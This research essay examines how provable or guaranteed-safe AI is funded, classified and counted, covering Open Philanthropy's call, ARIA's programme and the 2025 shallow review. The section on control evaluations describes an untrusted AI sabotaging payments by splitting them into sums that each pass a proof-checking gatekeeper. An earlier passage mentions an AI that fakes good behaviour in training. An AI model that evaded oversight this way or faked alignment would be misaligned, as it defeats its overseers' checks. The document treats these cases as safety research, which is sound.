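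The strict conditions require a proposal to deal with threats such as an AI that fakes good behaviour during training, or to avoid the problem altogether if the research succeeds. Guaranteed-safe AI handles this threat well. An AI secretly trying to cause a blackout can't operate the grid if the gatekeeper rejects every action without a valid proof, provided that the world model covers blackouts and the AI can't bypass the gatekeeper.

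Applicants also have to argue that the central problems are tractable, with some chance of feedback from the real world. This is harder, because nobody has shown how to write a world model for most of the settings in which a superintelligence would work. A narrow project on power grids could get that feedback, but Open Philanthropy would reasonably ask what it has to do with superintelligence. Feedback would be difficult to get for a broader project that addressed superintelligence directly.

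Guaranteed-safe AI might also not be new enough to qualify. Open Philanthropy says it wants agendas that haven't yet come to its attention, and by early 2025 guaranteed-safe AI already had a position paper by some of the best-known people in the field and a £59m government programme. A strict evaluator could reject it as an existing agenda. That would be perverse, since the other areas don't include it either, so a sensible evaluator would probably accept it.

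Open Philanthropy also prefers plans that could compete with today's language models in computational efficiency, although it will consider less efficient ones. It says it sets a high bar in this area because the topic is promising in the abstract but has failed to make clear progress, especially on efficiency, and because its own staff may lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal. It doesn't mention guaranteed-safe AI in either reason, but anyone who seeks funding for that work through this area has to overcome both concerns.

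Open Philanthropy's funding was suitable for starting a project. It would consider planning grants of three to six months, in which a researcher could write up the idea, consult advisers and find co-founders. ARIA's machine learning call began similarly, with three and a half months of planning. But ARIA had reserved £18m for the organisation that would do the work, while Open Philanthropy's grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5m.

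### A gatekeeper in a control evaluation

Guaranteed-safe AI might have done better under the heading of AI control, which its supporters rarely use. Dougherty describes it as a set of black-box tactics "closer to control", and Open Philanthropy listed control evaluations among its favourites. These evaluations test whether people can safely get useful work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage them. A blue team designs the safeguards, and a red team controls the untrusted AI and tries to do damage before the blue team stops it.

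Suppose an AI pays a company's suppliers. The blue team adds a gatekeeper that releases a payment only with a proof that it is below £10,000 and leaves at least £1m in the account. The red team instructs the AI to send 50 payments of £9,000 to a supplier that doesn't exist. Each payment comes with a valid proof, but the company loses £450,000. The blue team could then require each payment to match a delivery that a warehouse worker has confirmed, and the red team would look for a way to fake the confirmation.

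Such a project would meet the area's three requirements: a task like those that businesses need done, a set of safeguards, and a strong red team. It would also be useful to provable safety, because the contest reveals mistakes in the specification, which a proof can't find. But the result would be a measurement of how much sabotage gets through, so a team mainly interested in better verifiers would have to treat them as a means to that measurement.

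Open Philanthropy was most interested in tasks where the blue team can't win with standard security measures and has to rely on oversight by people or other AIs. If the gatekeeper stopped all sabotage by itself, which is what supporters of guaranteed-safe AI hope for, the task might look too easy to fund.

The gatekeeper would not have qualified under alternatives to adversarial training, another area Open Philanthropy favoured in the same cluster. Projects there must improve the worst-case behaviour of a single model, and Open Philanthropy explicitly rules out filters and monitors placed around it because an attacker may learn to evade them. This exclusion applies only to that area, and Open Philanthropy hoped to fund those safeguards as control evaluations instead.

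The table sorts provable-safety projects by the closest area in the call. The projects on specifications and AI-written software had to rely on the call's open clause.

| Project | Nearest area | Priority | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper for an untrusted AI | Control evaluations | Favourite | Needs a realistic task and a red team |
| Heuristic arguments about rare failures | White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Favourite | Very little |
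| Proofs about a small network | Toy models for interpretability | Ordinary | Should eventually teach something about language models |
| Proofs that training works in the limit | Theoretical study of inductive biases | Ordinary | Assumptions have to be realistic |
| Rebuilding a network in a form that people can verify | More transparent architectures | High bar | Has to produce a working language model, and converting parts of a network isn't enough |
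| World models and verified controllers | New moonshots | High bar | Has to be new, tractable and relevant to superintelligence |
| AI-written software with proofs | None | Open clause | Open Philanthropy's main concern is misaligned AI, not insecure software |
| Tools for writing and checking specifications | None | Open clause | No area covers how people state what they want in mathematics |

Open Philanthropy's call leaves out AI-written verified software, which is surprising because this is the most practical form of provable safety. ARIA devoted its cybersecurity call to it a year later. But Open Philanthropy's call focuses on AI systems that acquire goals nobody gave them, and even its area on jailbreaks gives accidents priority over deliberate attacks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose objections to formal verification came up earlier, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software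 but says it can't substitute for work on AI safety. A funder who agrees with him could support this work and still leave it out of a safety call.

The gap for specifications may matter more in the long run. In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), Dougherty argues that somebody should fund an organisation to help people state their requirements formally and check that the result means what they intended. He calls this a very important part of the case for formal methods and asks whether anyone is working on it. Atlas Computing, listed in the 2025 shallow review, was at least developing an editor for formal specifications earlier that year.

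### The reason Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy said the areas on its list were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant as a list of the most important research. It added that its priorities would probably change.

This explanation covers everything missing from the list, so it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy thought of provable safety. The evaluators may not have known the subject well, may have considered it unpromising, or may have expected ARIA to fund it. ARIA's £59m for Safeguarded AI was more than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas together. That would have been a good reason to fund other work, but Open Philanthropy did not give it, and nothing in the call favours one of these explanations over the others.

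An evaluator who doesn't know formal methods will find it hard to tell whether a proposed world model is realistic or whether a team can produce the proof it promises. Open Philanthropy admitted to this problem in all three areas with a high bar. An applicant under the open clause would probably face it too, and would have no area description to use as a guide to what a good proposal looks like.

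Open Philanthropy also listed other funders for applicants to try, including Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Foresight Institute, whose call names formal methods and theorem proving. The list left out ARIA, although ARIA's call for the software and interfaces of Safeguarded AI was open until 9 April 2025, six days before Open Philanthropy's deadline. A newcomer whose project suited this large programme would not have learned of it from Open Philanthropy's call.

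### Comments on the announcement

Open Philanthropy's staff also posted the list on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, under the title *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, and asked for feedback on their priorities. Nobody in the discussion there mentioned formal methods. The only comment on the Effective Altruism Forum announcement was about analysing and building the field.

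On the Alignment Forum, one commenter raised a different omission, regretting that so little of the list concerned how to build an AI that does what its developer intended. They wanted more work on training methods, such as those in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Another commenter doubted that ordinary research on these methods would help much, because companies would adopt them anyway if they made models more useful and ignore them if they didn't. The second commenter was more excited about the moonshots, from which the first expected little.

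The first commenter also suggested an area called "alignable systems design", in which researchers would design a whole AI system that does something interesting, combine several safety techniques in it, and show that it is both capable and safe. When asked for examples, the commenter didn't know of any existing work. Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA, with its gatekeeper and backup controller, is fairly close to this idea. But it was still a plan at the time, and neither commenter mentioned it.

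The omission of formal methods is weak evidence of how the field regarded them, because only a few people took part and they mostly discussed methods they knew from their own research. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI may have been reading ARIA's calls instead.

### What Open Philanthropy has paid for

The text of a call doesn't reliably show what a funder supports, because an open clause can admit work that the list omits and a funder can also make grants outside its calls. Accounts of Open Philanthropy's grants and interests conflict. The 2024 shallow review lists both it and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the funders of guaranteed-safe AI. A few months later, in the newsletter's January–February 2025 issue, Dougherty wrote that Open Philanthropy was out of touch with guaranteed-safe AI and "not interested". He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund wasn't taking part at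 all, even though some of the position paper's authors were involved in its selection process. In his view, only ARIA and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Tegmark, had any enthusiasm for funding it.

Each account has weaknesses. The reviewers name the funders but not the grants. Their entry covers several professors with wide interests, so Open Philanthropy could be listed because it gave one of them a grant for other research. Dougherty works in the field and has an interest in its getting more money. He offers no grant data and doesn't discuss Open Philanthropy's call. He made his remark while arguing with Hatfield-Dodds, who had called formal verification overrated.

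The two accounts may also be about different things. Through the NSF programme, Open Philanthropy helped pay for research on the safety of systems with learned components, in which proof was one optional method. A funder could support that work without being interested in world models and gatekeepers for advanced AI. If so, Dougherty is right about guaranteed-safe AI in the narrow sense, and the reviewers' list makes sense only if the agenda is defined broadly.

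Hatfield-Dodds replied that he had no strong opinion on how much money the field should get, and that by "overrated" he had meant that its supporters often make unrealistic claims. He thinks projects that strengthen or extend existing engineering practice are much more likely to succeed than attempts to build a new paradigm, so he would generally favour them. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's moonshot area was the wrong place to look for good work on provable safety. AI-written software with proofs was one of the better candidates, but Open Philanthropy had no area for it.

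Dougherty has since moved in the same direction. In late 2025 he dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from the newsletter's name. He still liked the position paper, but he found the idea "very scifi" and saw more value in easier, less controversial work that wouldn't happen by default. He also thought the word "guarantee" didn't suggest several imperfect layers of defence. In the same issue, he announced a grant from an unnamed funder for communications and strategy on securing AI with formal methods.

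## Whether classification affected visibility

Supporters of provable safety who think it gets too little attention could blame the way others classify it. They could argue that a survey's search method and headings determine which work it includes and how much appears under each heading. Readers and funders then rely on the survey, so attention, money and staff go to the work they can easily find there. Any of these steps could fail. A review might undercount a field that nobody looks up in it, or funders might read the review closely and still decide on other grounds.

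There is good evidence that the 2025 reviewers' method lowers the count for provable safety, but little evidence about who relies on that count and almost none that it affects funding or staffing.

### How the 2025 reviewers searched

For the 2025 shallow review, Arb Research collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv whose title or abstract included "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and all papers by any of about 120 AI safety researchers. The reviewers added every post on the Alignment Forum and every post about AI on LessWrong, a related discussion site. They also went through four people's collections of links, a year of Twitter and several conference pages.

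This gave the reviewers more than 3,000 links. A language model filtered these for relevance and suggested an agenda for each, but it made systematic omissions, so the reviewers went through the filtered links again by hand. About 700 made it into the review. The finished version has about 800, including many the reviewers added themselves. Before publishing, they asked ten friends to read the draft and 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise.

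None of the three search phrases comes from formal methods, where terms such as "formal verification" and "correct by construction" are used. The reviewers mention that some academics use "steerability" as a competing term for alignment, so they knew that a search could miss relevant work that used different terms.

Suppose two university teams each get a language model to write the control program for a painkiller pump, and each proves that the program never exceeds the hourly limit. One team's abstract presents the result as a contribution to AI safety, and the search finds it. The other team describes the same result as verified medical software, so the search misses its paper unless an author is among the 120 researchers or somebody has posted a link to the paper.

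The list of researchers helps people who are already well known in AI safety. *Guaranteed-Safe AI* names Tegmark and Dougherty among the vericoding benchmark's authors, so the list may have picked up that paper regardless of how its abstract was worded. A paper by verification specialists with no such co-author would have depended on its abstract.

The form in which researchers publish also affects visibility. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* concentrates on papers and blog posts and mostly leaves out code repositories. In formal methods, the repository is often the main result, because it contains the verifier or the machine-checked proofs. Most teams presumably write a paper as well, but the review could easily omit a library that other people use every day.

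The checks by outside experts should have corrected some of this. The reviewers thank Nora Ammann, Vanessa Kosoy and Tan Zhi Xuan, who co-wrote SafePlanBench, for helping with the review. They would probably have noticed if a prominent paper on guaranteed-safe AI were missing, but were less likely to notice a missing paper from a verification conference. The reviewers warn that an omission is "not strong negative evidence" about the relevance of a paper or researcher.

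### Verified software and the security exclusion

Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work meant to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects. It adds, "We don't cover security or resilience at all." It also excludes misuse, secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, among other topics.

The review still includes some work on verified software. Two of the five outputs it lists for guaranteed-safe AI are the vericoding benchmark and a set of AI tools that help people specify, write and verify code. But because the review excludes security research, it covers only some uses of those tools. A proof that a network manager admits only authorised devices is security research, so it falls outside the review. A proof that the software around an AI agent leaves it no way to escape is about containment, which fits the reviewers' definition of safety.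 Both proofs might use the same theorem prover and cover some of the same code.

People who work on AI safety disagree about this boundary. Ammann, replying to critics of guaranteed-safe AI, argued that securing all critical software would be a major achievement even if the approach never extended to physical systems. She pointed out that AI tools that find bugs help attackers as much as defenders, whereas a proof that a program has no exploitable bugs helps only the defender. One critic, who had attended the workshop behind the position paper, answered that better software security would be great but wasn't really an AI safety agenda, and later clarified that it could be part of one.

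Other participants thought the separation made no sense. One said that software security helps AI control, which depends on an untrusted model not being able to break out of the system around it. Another imagined a developer that builds a trustworthy AI and plans to use it to slow a dangerous race. If a hostile state steals a copy and uses it for the opposite purpose, the plan fails, however well the developer aligned the model. This person added that leading developers were nowhere near being able to stop such a theft.

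The containment argument seems better than the theft argument because it concerns what the AI itself does. The theft argument also makes security important, but by that standard almost anything a safety plan depends on would count as safety research, including the building's physical security. The reviewers had to limit what they included, and they said their list was already too long to read.

Still, the exclusion could soon make the count misleading. ARIA has moved its applications work to cybersecurity and now emphasises resilience. If the next edition keeps the same rule, it will exclude most of those projects, and provable safety could appear to shrink even though more people worked on it.

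### Five outputs or sixteen

The 2025 review lists five outputs under guaranteed-safe AI, about 0.6% of all the outputs it covers. Three other entries contain work that also aims at some kind of guarantee, and adding them brings the count to 16. The table includes two of the largest entries for comparison.

| Entry | Outputs | Share of about 800 | Problems with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5 | 0.6% | Includes an essay and a workshop report |
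| Scientist AI | 2 | 0.3% | One of the two seems to be in the wrong entry |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | 0.5% | At least two also appear in other entries |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | 0.6% | One is a critique of the research |
| All four | 16 | 2.0% | Depends on a broad definition |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 5.5% | |
| Various red-teaming | 57 | 7.1% | Includes Open Philanthropy's list of research directions |

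The output that seems misplaced is about the pitfalls of "AI scientists", which are AI systems that automate scientific research and have little to do with Bengio's Scientist AI. The critique is David Matolcsi's account of obstacles in ARC's research agenda.

The shared items come from the UK's AI Security Institute. One sketches a safety case that relies on debate between AI systems, and the reviewers list it under asymptotic guarantees, debate, and using AI to solve alignment. Adding up the lists in every entry therefore counts some works more than once. The total is 826, or 772 without the section on companies, so 800 is a reasonable round figure for either.

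Whether the other three entries belong in the count is debatable. Asymptotic guarantees have a good claim, because ARIA widened its plan for guaranteed-safe AI to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees". Heuristic explanations have a reasonable claim, because ARC's researchers want predictions about a network's behaviour that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. That would be a guarantee about the method, but not proof that the network is safe. Scientist AI has the weakest claim, because its safety is supposed to come mainly from its lack of goals.

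Dropping the misplaced output, the critique and the two shared items would leave 12, or 1.5%. A more generous count could keep those four and add the three outputs on causal abstractions, where researchers verify that a network implements a particular algorithm, and the six under Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, because ARIA funds her for work on guaranteed-safe AI. That would make 25, or about 3%.

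The share therefore ranges from 0.6% to 3%, depending on which entries are counted. Even the most generous count is well below the 44 outputs for sparse coding. If a large body of provable safety research isn't visible in the review, the reviewers either missed it or ruled it out of scope, because the other entries contain too little of it.

The staff estimates give some reason to suspect that the search missed papers on guaranteed-safe AI, which has five outputs and an estimated 10–100 people. The reviewers estimated 10–50 people for each of three agendas with more outputs: removing dangerous knowledge from models (18), studying how networks change during training (14), and studying the geometry of their internal representations (13). But theory also tends to be slow, and the staff estimate for guaranteed-safe AI could be too high.

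ARIA's 22 theory projects show how much the search could matter. If each had published one paper during the year, and the reviewers had found and listed them all, the entry would have had 27 outputs instead of five. That would still be fewer than sparse coding had, but the field would have looked busy. Nobody seems to have counted what those teams published.

Arb Research published its code and about 3,300 candidate links, so anyone can check why a paper is missing from the review. Either the search missed it, in which case it isn't among the candidates, or a person or the language model filtered it out. A researcher could also repeat the search with "formal verification" as an extra phrase and count the relevant papers it finds. That would test the first step in the argument much better than anything available now.

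### Who relies on the reviews

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is partly for new researchers, who need to know their options and whom to ask about them. Some readers use the reviews this way. One commented that the review is "an amazing resource" that improves their understanding of the field's layout every year. Another commenter, apparently from the research fellowship PIBBSS, suggested its alumni as contributors to later editions. People who train researchers therefore know about the review, but the offer is not evidence that they use it to guide anyone's career.

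Six posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link to the 2025 review, not counting comments. This is a small number, but most people who use a directory never write about it. One of the posts is the reviewers' own companion essay, two are entries in a self-study journal, and another is about which kinds of alignment research would be good for all sentient beings. Provable safety does not appear in any of the six titles.

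The evidence about funders is weaker still. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 review, so it evidently thought a survey of the field was worth having, but that doesn't show that its grant evaluators consult it. Funders do sometimes cite reports on the field. In a call for better tests of AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2025* on the lack of clear standards for assessing risk, but it does so to show that a problem exists, not to choose among research agendas.

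No funder, career adviser or training programme appears to have said publicly that it used a shallow review to decide what to support. Funding calls can also influence the reviews. The 2025 review lists Open Philanthropy's research directions, which were part of a funding call, as an output.

Open Philanthropy left provable safety off the list of research areas in its early 2025 technical call, although the 2023 review had been public for over a year and the 2024 edition named Open Philanthropy among the funders of provable safety. The call is the best available test of whether classification affected visibility, and the omission counts against the argument that it did.

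The list favoured areas that its evaluators already knew. Evaluators can learn from a review that another field exists, but a description that took about two hours to write won't give them the expertise to judge proposals in it. They would need to hire or consult somebody who has verified real systems.

### Whether money and staff followed

The largest sum in the field, ARIA's £59m, did not depend on any review, because it went to a programme that David Dalrymple designed and directed around his own agenda. The 2023 review's entry for his plan already listed the British state as a funder. The money helped make the agenda prominent enough for reviewers to describe it at length, so at least part of the causation goes from funding to classification.

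There is little sign of new funders since then. For 2025, the reviewers list Manifund, ARIA, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Canadian institutions Mila and CIFAR. Manifund, a platform for funding individual projects, is the only clear addition to the previous year's list. The reviewers do not say how much it gave or how it heard about the work.

The staff estimates are too rough to establish growth. The agenda's share of the listed outputs fell, from 3 of about 300 links in 2024 to 5 of about 800 in 2025. A difference of two papers means very little, and the years are hard to compare because the 2025 search covered many more academic papers on alignment and the reviewers had moved Bengio's work to its own entry. Still, the entry's record isn't evidence that a clear heading attracts researchers.

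The people who complain that others overlook provable safety don't blame its classification. Dougherty blamed funders' lack of interest. Omohundro, who considers formal methods underrated, blames much earlier events. He says Alan Turing proved properties of a program in 1949, but programmers kept choosing "sloppy" design over verified design. He thinks a 1979 article by three leading computer scientists, who argued against the emphasis on verification, set the subject back by decades.

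Omohundro's history is one-sided, since verifying a large program was also extremely laborious for most of that time. But if he is even partly right, the neglect began long before anyone published a review of the AI safety field, and listing provable safety under a better heading would do little to end it.

Supporters can also reach newcomers without the reviews, through Dougherty's newsletter and the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series. In February 2026 the series' organisers posted *Proving safety for narrow AI outputs* (2026), a talk by Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing. To find out whether headings matter, someone would have to ask people who recently joined the field how they first heard of it, and compare them with people who considered joining but went elsewhere. There seems to be no such survey.

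### Doubts about whether it can work

Funders and researchers may know about provable safety but doubt that it will succeed. Andrew Dickson, whom the 2025 reviewers list among the agenda's critics, presents the most detailed version of this doubt. He accepts that formal verification is useful for software, but argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the worst threats from AI involve people, diseases and societies that nobody can describe precisely enough for a proof.

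One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check the lander's computer systems for design errors in every permitted situation, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

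Dickson expects the problem to be much worse in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that a DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that the risk from its products stays below a fixed bound. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also doubts that AI will help with such models before it becomes dangerous itself.

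Ammann answers that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. Everything it implies about the world must be true, even if it leaves a lot out. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is vague, but it is enough to prove that a material that melts at 80 degrees stays solid.

She applies the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair lets the virus in. If the virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, that would take 30,000 checks instead of a simulation of a whole body. The method would also reject some harmless products, including useful gene therapies, because they enter cells too.

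Ammann is right that Dickson asks for more precision than a safety proof needs. But her answer makes the individual checks the difficult part. Each check needs a model of how two proteins interact that never wrongly rules out an infection. The model must also be precise enough to approve most harmless sequences, because a machine that refuses every order is safe but useless. The critic from the workshop thought that useful models of this kind were not feasible for complicated systems and asked to see a demonstration. Another participant replied that less than a year had passed since the position paper, which was fair at the time. ARIA later stopped its machine learning and applications work before the main phase, so there is still no demonstration with a physical system.

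Ammann doesn't claim that the approach will definitely succeed, and she considers it unsuitable for chatbots, but she argues that it deserves serious investment as part of a wider portfolio. Dalrymple and colleagues went further in the position paper, calling the approach necessary and the main alternatives inadequate. The critic complained that supporters discuss simple, closed settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and the most advanced AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. The critic acknowledged that this is partly because different people make different arguments, but the inconsistency could still make a funder wary.

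A funder who agrees with Dickson would leave provable safety off a list regardless of how reviewers classified it. Such doubts also appear in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of experts, where both kinds of provable safety ranked below the middle. But no funder has publicly given these doubts as its reason, so this explanation is also only plausible. It would explain how Open Philanthropy could have known about the field for years without inviting applications in it.

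### A small field that publishes elsewhere

Provable safety may also get little notice because there isn't much of it. Delaney and colleagues classified only about 3% of company papers as safety by design. This is close to the 2% in the recount of the shallow review, although the two counts used different methods and covered different organisations. Their similarity makes it less likely that the low figure is just a result of how one search was done, but neither count is good evidence about universities, where most formal methods researchers work.

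Academics in formal methods have their own conferences, journals and funders, which could explain why the reviewers found so few of their papers. Being left out did not necessarily hurt these academics. A professor who verifies train controllers gets students, grants and promotion through other computer scientists, and may never have heard of the shallow reviews. An unaffiliated researcher who wants to build a gatekeeper for advanced AI depends much more on the AI safety community and would lose more from being hard to find there.

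The effects of classification are also hard to separate from those of publishing elsewhere. If reviewers don't search verification conferences, they find little verification research, so they have no reason to create a larger heading for it, and verification researchers have no reason to describe their work as AI safety. The reviews don't establish that this has happened, but it is the most believable way classification could matter, since it doesn't require any funder to read the list.

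### When a separate entry exaggerates

Classification can also make a field look bigger. Guaranteed-safe AI is one of the 74 entries outside the companies section of the 2025 review, which gives it 1.4% of the entries but only 0.6% of the outputs. Sparse coding is also one entry, with about nine times as many outputs. Both get a short description, an explanation of how the research could help, a list of people and a staff estimate. A reader who skims the headings would take them for agendas of similar size.

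Splitting related work between entries also affects how visible it is. The four entries in the recount make up 5.4% of the entries but only 2% of the outputs. Counting only the papers in the main entry underestimates how much research aims at guarantees, and counting entries overestimates it.

Guaranteed-safe AI gets no special treatment here, since 25 of the 74 entries have five outputs or fewer. A directory should arguably be generous to small fields, because established ones are easy to find without help. The shallow reviews, at least, have given guaranteed-safe AI a prominent place every year, so supporters who say that classification hides their work would have a stronger case against research maps that put it under a broad heading or leave it out.

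Being left out of general funding calls did not stop provable safety from getting money either. A researcher whose project suited ARIA's programme would have gained little from a mention of provable safety in Open Philanthropy's call. Such a mention would matter more now than in 2024, because a researcher who wants to prove that an AI controller won't overload a power grid currently has to look to general funders.
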